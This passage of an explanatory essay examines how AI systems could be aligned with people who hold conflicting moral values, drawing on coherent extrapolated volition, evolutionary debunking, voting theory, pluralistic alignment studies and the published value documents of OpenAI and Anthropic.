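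Critics object that evolution also produced ambition, the urge to dominate and hostility to outsiders, and that concern for all humanity came late. Supporters reply that the ability to reflect on our desires and overrule them evolved too. People put warning labels on sugary food, for example, because they crave sugar but would rather avoid diabetes. This is a good reply, but it means an AI would have to know what people would want on reflection to know which evolved desires to overrule. That is the idealisation the proposal was meant to replace. Evolutionary psychology may well be a useful place to start looking for human values, but it doesn't avoid the question of whether reflection would make people agree.

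### If some moral views are simply true

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. They may see inherited differences in values as similar to inherited differences in mathematical ability, which affect how well people do sums but not what the correct answers are. On this view, the right target for AI is the true morality, whatever people are born to prefer.

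The philosopher Richard Chappell defended a view like this in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, arguing that Bob and Sally really do disagree about abortion, even if no argument could move either of them. He held that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents, but that some humans may be incurably unreasonable. Bob could therefore be mistaken even if he is too illogical for anyone to persuade.

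A realist can therefore accept all four premises of the diversity argument and deny that they matter. The realist grants that a single target would override some people's values, but holds that some people's values are wrong. If "aligned with humanity" means agreeing with everyone, the argument's conclusion still holds, but the realist thinks agreeing with everyone is the wrong aim.

CEV covers part of this view. Yudkowsky points out that if everyone who heard the case for a moral truth with an open mind would accept it, that truth would be among their extrapolated wishes. The two proposals differ over truths that some people would reject even after ideal reflection, and the realist has a practical problem with these. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, classify "whatever values the true moral theory endorses" as an indirect target, because it doesn't specify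 what those values are. They add that many moral concepts are hard to formalise or measure. Some realists expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to discover moral truths itself. It might, but it would also have to act on them, and its developers could check its conclusions only against their own moral judgement. If Carl and Dana were the developers, they would disagree about whether it had got the answer right.

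### Whether evolution discredits our values

Evolutionary psychologists might look to natural selection to find out what people value, but some philosophers see it as a reason to distrust those values. Dale and Saad explain the worry with an example adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that somebody once gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have any reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It favored some values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, not because they were true.

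In its broadest form, the debunking argument discredits every value we have, which would leave developers with no idea what to align an AI with. Telling it to follow the true morality wouldn't help, because choosing to do that is itself a value judgement. This is a bigger problem for the realist than for a supporter of CEV, since CEV doesn't assume that people's wishes track any independent truth. Sharon Street, who made one of the best-known debunking arguments, concluded that moral facts depend on people's attitudes, so moral facts could have been different if people had evolved differently. Anyone who accepts that conclusion gives up the realist's assurance that Carl or Dana must be wrong.

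More modest debunking arguments target particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolutionary explanations undermine egoistic values but not universal benevolence. A similar argument could apply to Carl's preference for his cousin. We would expect natural selection to produce that preference, so perhaps he should trust it less. If the argument persuaded him, it would reduce the disagreement that information had seemed unable to change.

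Carl can reply that Dana's concern for strangers is probably partly genetic too, judging by Bates's results, though this doesn't show that natural selection favoured impartiality. She might well have sided with him if she had inherited his leanings. That alone doesn't discredit her view, just as the heritability of mathematical talent doesn't discredit a proof. But mathematicians can check a proof whatever talents they were born with, whereas there is no agreed way to check whether strangers matter as much as cousins.

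Dale and Saad acknowledge that debunking arguments are extremely controversial. They think developers have to deal with them anyway, because even an unsound one might lead an AI to change its values. They prefer a parliamentary approach, in which several moral views share influence over what the AI does.

### Whether inherited values are more authentic

Miller asked whether a person's stated values or the values their genes would predict are more authentically their own when the two differ. For example, a woman whose genes incline her to question authority might grow up in a strict sect and sincerely believe in obedience. An AI meant to serve her values would have to treat that belief either as one of them or as something the sect imposed on her.

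There is some reason to favor her genetic inclinations over the sect's teaching. The sect's leaders taught her to obey partly because it suited them, whereas nobody designed her genes to make her useful to somebody else. If she left and spent years among people with other beliefs, she might become more independent and feel that she had finally found herself. There is also mixed evidence that genetic influence on political attitudes grows once people leave home, which would support the same view.

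But Ruth didn't choose her genes any more than she chose her upbringing. The same genes can lead to opposite views in different surroundings, as Ahlskog found among rich and poor Swedes, so her genetic disposition isn't a second set of opinions beneath the ones she holds. People also reject some of the tendencies they inherit. Alcoholism is heritable, but a recovering alcoholic who values sobriety is not betraying their true self. Fred's hatred of Steve might also be partly genetic, and he would still be horrified to have acted on it.

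CEV instead tests whether a person would endorse an influence after understanding it. Bob no longer accepts his Christian upbringing as a reason to oppose abortion, so its effect on him shouldn't count. Another woman might understand just as clearly how her church had shaped her and be grateful for it, so its effect on her would count. This test treats genes and upbringing alike, which seems right. But a thorough enough upbringing could also teach Ruth to endorse her obedience. Her endorsement wouldn't mean much unless she knew other ways of life, and it isn't obvious when she would have seen enough of them.

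Ruth's genes could at most be a clue to what she would decide, and a weak one, because DNA predicts individual values poorly. Yudkowsky thinks that humans shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond the point where the friend would readily agree, so if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a human friend should accept his decision. Yudkowsky would allow a superintelligent AI to go further, on the assumption that it could predict what Fred would later regret. That wouldn't justify an AI in overruling Ruth because of her polygenic score, which is too poor a predictor of her values to show what she would regret.

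## Ways to build one target for people who disagree

Premise 4 of the diversity argument is that a single target must override some people's values. We can test this premise by supposing that humanity stays evenly split on a moral question no matter how people are raised, what they learn or how long they reflect. Developers could average the two positions, hold a vote, look for principles that both sides accept as fair, or build an AI that gives different people different answers.

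### Averages that match nobody

If half of a population is at −1 on a moral scale and the other half is at +1, the average is 0, a position nobody holds. On the question of whether a chatbot should explain assisted dying to terminally ill adults who ask about it, −1 might mean a firm refusal and +1 a full answer. A target of 0 would then be an evasive half-answer that satisfies neither side.

How bad this is depends on how people feel about near misses.

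| Target | People it matches exactly | Average distance | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 50% | 1 | 2 |

If people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance, 0 is the best of the three targets. If it grows in proportion to the distance, the three tie, and if only an exact match counts, 0 is the worst. Averaging may work well enough for taxes, because a middle rate can be a real compromise. It fails on questions where both sides think the halfway position is worthless.

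Developers who train a model on human feedback also combine people's preferences, often without choosing a rule for doing so. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) cites a finding that such training in effect uses a Borda count, a voting rule that gives points for each place in a ranking. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, while 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for first place and one for second, A gets 120 points, B gets 140 and C gets 40. Training therefore favors B, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A. There is a case for B, since no rater ranks it last, but the majority's first choice loses without anyone having decided that it should.

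### Votes that go round in circles

A vote at least produces a position that somebody holds, but with three or more options it may not produce a winner. For example, a health service might want an AI to allocate donor kidneys, and three equally large groups of citizens might rank the possible rules as follows.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Youngest first | Sickest first | Longest wait first |
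| Group 2 | Sickest first | Longest wait first | Youngest first |
| Group 3 | Longest wait first | Youngest first | Sickest first |

Two of the three groups prefer "youngest first" to "sickest first", and two of the three prefer "sickest first" to "longest wait first". But two of the three prefer "longest wait first" to "youngest first", so every rule loses to another. The result therefore depends on the order of voting. If citizens first choose between "youngest first" and "sickest first", and then compare the winner with "longest wait first", "longest wait first" wins. An official who preferred a different rule could get it by changing the order.

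In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no way of combining rankings avoids all such trouble. Arrow's theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one group ranking without cycles. It shows that no such rule can meet three conditions at once:

- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
- The group's ranking of x and y depends only on how people rank those two.
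- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

The Borda count breaks the second condition. A would have beaten B by 60 to 40 if the 100 raters had compared only those two answers, but it lost only because C was also on the list.

Arrow's theorem still leaves room for groups to make fair decisions. A majority vote between two options meets all three conditions. Majority voting also can't produce cycles if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options closer to their own position, because the middle voter's position then beats every other. And the theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone, so it doesn't apply to a rule that also counts how strongly people feel. Such a rule requires someone to judge whether one person's strong feeling equals another's.

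Libert and colleagues say they have argued elsewhere that no single system can be fairly aligned with several parties who disagree. Any such proof depends on the conditions that define "fairly", and people can reasonably give up one of them.

These calculations don't depend on why people disagree. The average is 0 whether the half of the population at −1 inherited its position or learned it at school, and the kidney vote produces the same cycle either way. Catholics and Protestants have disagreed for five centuries over doctrines that aren't genetically inherited. Genes matter here only because they might make a disagreement more likely to last, and this test already assumes that it lasts.

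### Principles that both sides could accept

Gabriel, who compared the six kinds of target, considers several ways to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair.

One way is to look for rules that people accept for different reasons. A Muslim may oppose torture because God forbids it, and an atheist because it causes suffering. An AI needs only the rule against torture, not either reason for it. Human rights are the obvious candidate for a shared political minimum, and the wide approval of cooperative rules across societies suggests that some minimum exists. But it would settle few disputes. Nearly everyone accepts a right to life, for example, but they still disagree about whether it covers a foetus or whether a dying patient may give it up. Answering those questions would make the minimum more useful, but would also override more people's views.

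Another way, which Gabriel takes from the philosopher John Rawls, is to ask what people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", where they don't know what moral beliefs or position in society they will have. Someone who didn't know whether they would be at −1 or +1 would have good reason to reject an AI that imposes one half's view on everybody.

The veil doesn't remove every disagreement, however, because two people who are equally ignorant of their own interests can still want different principles if they feel differently about risk. For example, one policy might be worth 10 to half of the population and nothing to the other half, while another is worth 4 to everyone. A person who goes by the average will choose the first (5 against 4), while a cautious person will choose the second to avoid ending up with nothing.

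The third way is to combine people's views by voting or deliberation, which has the same problems as the kidney vote. But those problems are less serious if people are choosing a procedure they can later revise than if they are choosing values permanently.

### The moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues also want a target that people with opposed politics can endorse, but their method changes what people are asked about. They reject averages and popular votes because both discard context. A parent in a family of 12 and a single person in a city may need different advice, and an average of their values suits neither. They also reject "bridging", which selects the statements that the most varied groups support. An earlier project used bridging to let members of the public write principles for an AI. The results included "The AI should always do the right thing", which gives a model no guidance,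 and "The AI should not give advice", which would leave a chatbot of little use.

Their alternative, the moral graph, starts with a chatbot interviewing each participant about a situation, such as a girl asking whether to have an abortion, and about choices the participant has made in their own life. The chatbot asks what they paid attention to when they chose, then lists those things, such as whether the girl can make her own choice, on a "values card". Participants then compare pairs of cards and judge which is wiser for that situation. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who had learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because the wiser value already balances the other against a further concern. The graph records these judgements, and a model would answer by the values that rank as wisest for the situation.

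In the trial with 500 Americans, 89.1% felt that the process represented them well, and about the same share thought the result was fair. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top, although nobody had told the participants whose experience should count. A simple vote would have been less likely to produce that result, because such women are a minority.

The method gets some of this agreement by leaving out the hardest disagreement. If a participant says "Abortion is Murder", Klingefjord and colleagues treat this as an ideological statement, and the chatbot turns the conversation to the participant's own choices. That is sensible when the aim is to advise one girl. But the belief that abortion is killing is more than a slogan, and a card about finding wise relatives for the girl to talk to leaves it out.

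The same circle could also appear in the graph. If participants judged three cards in the pattern of the kidney vote, they would rank each card as wiser than one of the others and less wise than the third. Klingefjord and colleagues think that knowing each value's context, and how people come to prefer one value to another, can help with some impasses of this kind. Their trial produced a graph but didn't train a model on it, so it couldn't show whether such a model would behave as the participants wanted.

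### Three kinds of pluralism

The remaining option is to stop looking for one answer. Researchers distinguish three forms of pluralistic alignment, which *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets.

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of views that people actually hold, such as more car-free streets, more with exemptions, or no change. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
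- **Steerable pluralism** means following a perspective that someone specifies. If a user gives priority to people who have trouble walking, the answer should apply that priority faithfully.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people give it. If 50% of residents want more car-free streets, so should 50% of the model's answers.

These forms would give very different answers to the population at −1 and +1. An Overton model would explain both views of assisted dying to everyone. A steerable model would answer each person based on their own view, if they stated it. A distributional model would choose at random, giving each side's answer half the time. That is useful for predicting a survey but odd as advice, because a user would get the opposite of their own view half the time.

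A distributional model can also match a population's overall answers exactly while getting each group's answers wrong. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, one group chooses option A 80% of the time and another group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still chooses A 50% of the time overall, as the population does, so developers who check only the total will miss the mistake.

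Researchers have tested Overton pluralism much less often than the other two approaches. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 studies that stated both an aim and the people whose views defined success. These included 18 tests of distributional pluralism, 16 of steerable pluralism and four of Overton pluralism. The tests add up to more than 29 because some studies tested several combinations of aim and people.

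### Experiments and their costs

One worry about pluralism is that it will make AI less safe, because some people tolerate answers that others find harmful. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues asked 1,095 Americans and Germans to rate a chatbot's answers to prompts about gender. People who rated the same answer disagreed about 85% of the time. The researchers then trained seven models to be less toxic, using five ways of handling the disagreement.

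| Ratings used in training | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All of them | 0.242 |
| The average for each answer | 0.229 |
| The majority's rating | 0.158 |
| One rater, chosen at random | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that including more perspectives makes models safer. Their results are clearly evidence against using only unanimous ratings, though that method may have done worse partly because it leaves so little data to train on. The results are weaker evidence against averaging, which did almost as well as keeping every rating. Perhaps averaging worked because people differ by degrees about how toxic an answer is, so a middle score is still meaningful. The researchers also measured toxicity by a single standard, the judgements of another AI model, which matched those of human experts 85% of the time. People who disagree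 about what counts as toxic might also disagree about whether the trained models had improved.

In the same study, models trained only to reduce toxicity improved by 0.243 on that measure, while models trained for both low toxicity and emotional awareness improved by 0.159, about a third less. The models trained for both were also no better on emotional awareness than models trained for that alone. Models trained on men's ratings were slightly more toxic than models trained on women's. A company that gave each group a model trained on its own ratings would therefore give some groups a model that others consider less safe.

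Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026), in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, tested steering by showing models a set of opinions typical of some group, such as Turks or Republicans, and having them predict the group's answers to other questions. The opinions came either from surveys or from a model, which guessed them without human help by choosing the set of answers that fitted together best. On opinions from different countries, the largest model was right 71.7% of the time with guessed examples and 71.2% with survey examples. It also contradicted itself less often with the guessed examples, so steering doesn't have to make a model less consistent.

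But steering produced no significant gain for Nigeria or Russia, and it made predictions for Brazil worse. It helped with Democrats and Republicans but not Independents, and one small model did worse with steering on three of the four datasets. A prediction counted as right if it matched the group's most common answer. Most variation in values lies within countries, so a model that assumes a Nigerian user has typical Nigerian values will often be wrong about that user, and would usually do better to ask.

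Distributional training has had less predictable side effects. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on the spread of Americans' answers to survey questions about politics, religion and culture. On questions the model hadn't seen, training reduced the average distance between its answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13, where zero is a perfect match. But a version of the same model trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* unintentionally lost some of its creative ability. Larger models may be less affected.

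None of these three experiments measured whether people with opposed values thought the finished model served them. The moral graph trial came closer to measuring this, although it had no finished model.

### What the laboratories do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish one document for everybody, and neither company tries to settle every moral question in it. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, in October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

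In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the revision with the previous version. According to him, the red lines are unchanged, and only the Spec itself can set "root-level" rules, which users can't remove. Users can explicitly override the next level of principles. Weak defaults, the level below, can give way without an explicit request if the context suggests otherwise.

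On a disputed question such as abortion, the model is supposed to be objective by default. A Catholic user can ask for a Catholic perspective and get one, but the model isn't supposed to assume she wants one because it guesses she would like the answer. This combines a common starting point with steering that the user controls.

The Spec also limits what a model may do with its predictions of people's wishes. The model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email, but according to the passage Mowshowitz quotes, it should not treat its guess about what the user would eventually decide as a decision already made. This is nearly the opposite of coherent extrapolated volition, under which an AI would act on such predictions for all of humanity.

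OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human values because instructions don't cover every situation. OpenAI also argues that models should follow instructions because, if it trained them to obey only those it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its *Claude's Constitution* is the final authority on the character and behaviour it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent" that can handle moral uncertainty and disagreement. It also sets a few hard constraints, such as never providing meaningful help with a bioweapons attack (Fortune, 2026).

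Both approaches have a drawback for people who disagree with the company. Users can see an explicit default and ask to change it, but no list of defaults covers everything. Judgement can cover the remaining cases, but users will find it harder to tell whose values it reflects. Klingefjord and colleagues similarly complain that with constitutions in general, several principles may apply to one answer and nobody can tell which decided it. Both companies say their models don't yet fully behave as the documents describe.

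### Whether a shared procedure is a single target

"Follow each user's choice, within these limits" is one rule that applies to everyone, so it counts as a single target in the diversity argument's sense. People at −1 and people at +1 can use the same AI and both get answers they accept. If there were nothing else to consider, premise 4 would be false.

But many people also care about what the AI does for others. Someone who thinks that assisted dying is killing doesn't just want a chatbot that never mentions it to them. Let 1 be the loss to a person from getting what they consider the wrong answer, and let k be their loss from the other half of the population getting it. If the AI gives everyone the −1 answer, people at −1 lose nothing and people at +1 lose 1 + k, so the average loss is (1 + k) ÷ 2. If the AI gives each half its own answer, everyone loses k. Letting people choose is better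 on average when

k < (1 + k) ÷ 2, or k < 1

that is, when people care more about their own answers than about other people's. On diets or prayer, most people in a tolerant society probably do. On assisted dying or abortion, many don't, and they won't regard an AI that serves both sides as neutral.

A procedure's limits and defaults give it moral content, which answers the objection that a procedure has none and so can't be a target. A default of objectivity suits people who like to hear both sides of a question better than people who think it is settled. Limits also favour some people over others. A ban on helping with bioweapons overrides the wishes of the few who want such help, and hardly anyone minds, but a ban on explaining assisted dying would override the wishes of half of the imagined population.

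At present, the companies' values set those limits. When a company is open about them, people can see the limits but don't get a vote on them. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues wrote the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution for Anthropic, with contributions from several Claude models and comments from outside reviewers. Fortune points out that the 2023 version drew on sources as different as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, objects that the new document doesn't establish who has to approve changes to it. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* credits Anthropic with unusual openness, including about generally putting its own interests ahead of users'.

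LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that this makes alignment mainly a matter of governance. Even an AI with a perfectly specified objective and completely transparent workings could serve one group to the detriment of another. LaCroix would therefore ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and with what trade-offs, and would want institutions through which the people affected can contest the answers. LaCroix seems right about the limits of engineering, but some defaults may not need such an institution, since users who dislike a default can often change it themselves.

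### Decisions with only one outcome

Pluralism doesn't work well when people have to share one result. A chatbot can describe three ways of allocating kidneys, but each kidney can go to only one patient. Wu and Bodhwani accept that combining preferences into a single response can be useful when a system must act. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the moral graph is not the best tool for conflicts in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

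AI agents already face small decisions of this kind. Libert and colleagues put nine leading models in three simulated jobs where they had to act or decline to act. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. An engineer asks it to intervene at once, but it has been instructed to wait for a manager's approval. The agent can't avoid the choice by presenting both sides, because the leak continues while it waits.

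The researchers tested whether a model chose consistently, without marking either choice as correct. They wrote each scenario in five wordings and at five levels of seriousness, and ran each combination 100 times. Changing only the wording could shift how often a model acted by as much as 99 percentage points. No model was consistent across all three jobs. An accident of wording would have decided whether people who wanted caution or people who wanted quick action got their way, which is harder to defend than a target that openly favours one side.

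Better training might make the choices consistent, but somebody would still lose. Defenders of pluralism can reply that losing matters less when the procedure is fair. Voters who lose an election don't usually conclude that the state has stopped representing them, and they can try again next time. An AI could also leave such decisions to a legislature or a hospital board and only advise. This is a good reply if "aligned with humanity" means following procedures that people accept. If it means agreeing with each person's values, premise 4 is true of these decisions, but it is also true of any law that passes without unanimous support.

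Some decisions that seem to allow only one outcome can be split between people who disagree. A health service transplants many kidneys a year, so it could allocate a third of them by age, a third by sickness and a third by waiting time, and the supporters of each rule would get their way a third of the time. Countries can pass different abortion laws, although that does little for people who disagree with their neighbours. But if governments used an AI to decide whether to cool the planet by dimming sunlight, everyone would have to live with the same outcome, including the people who had voted against it.
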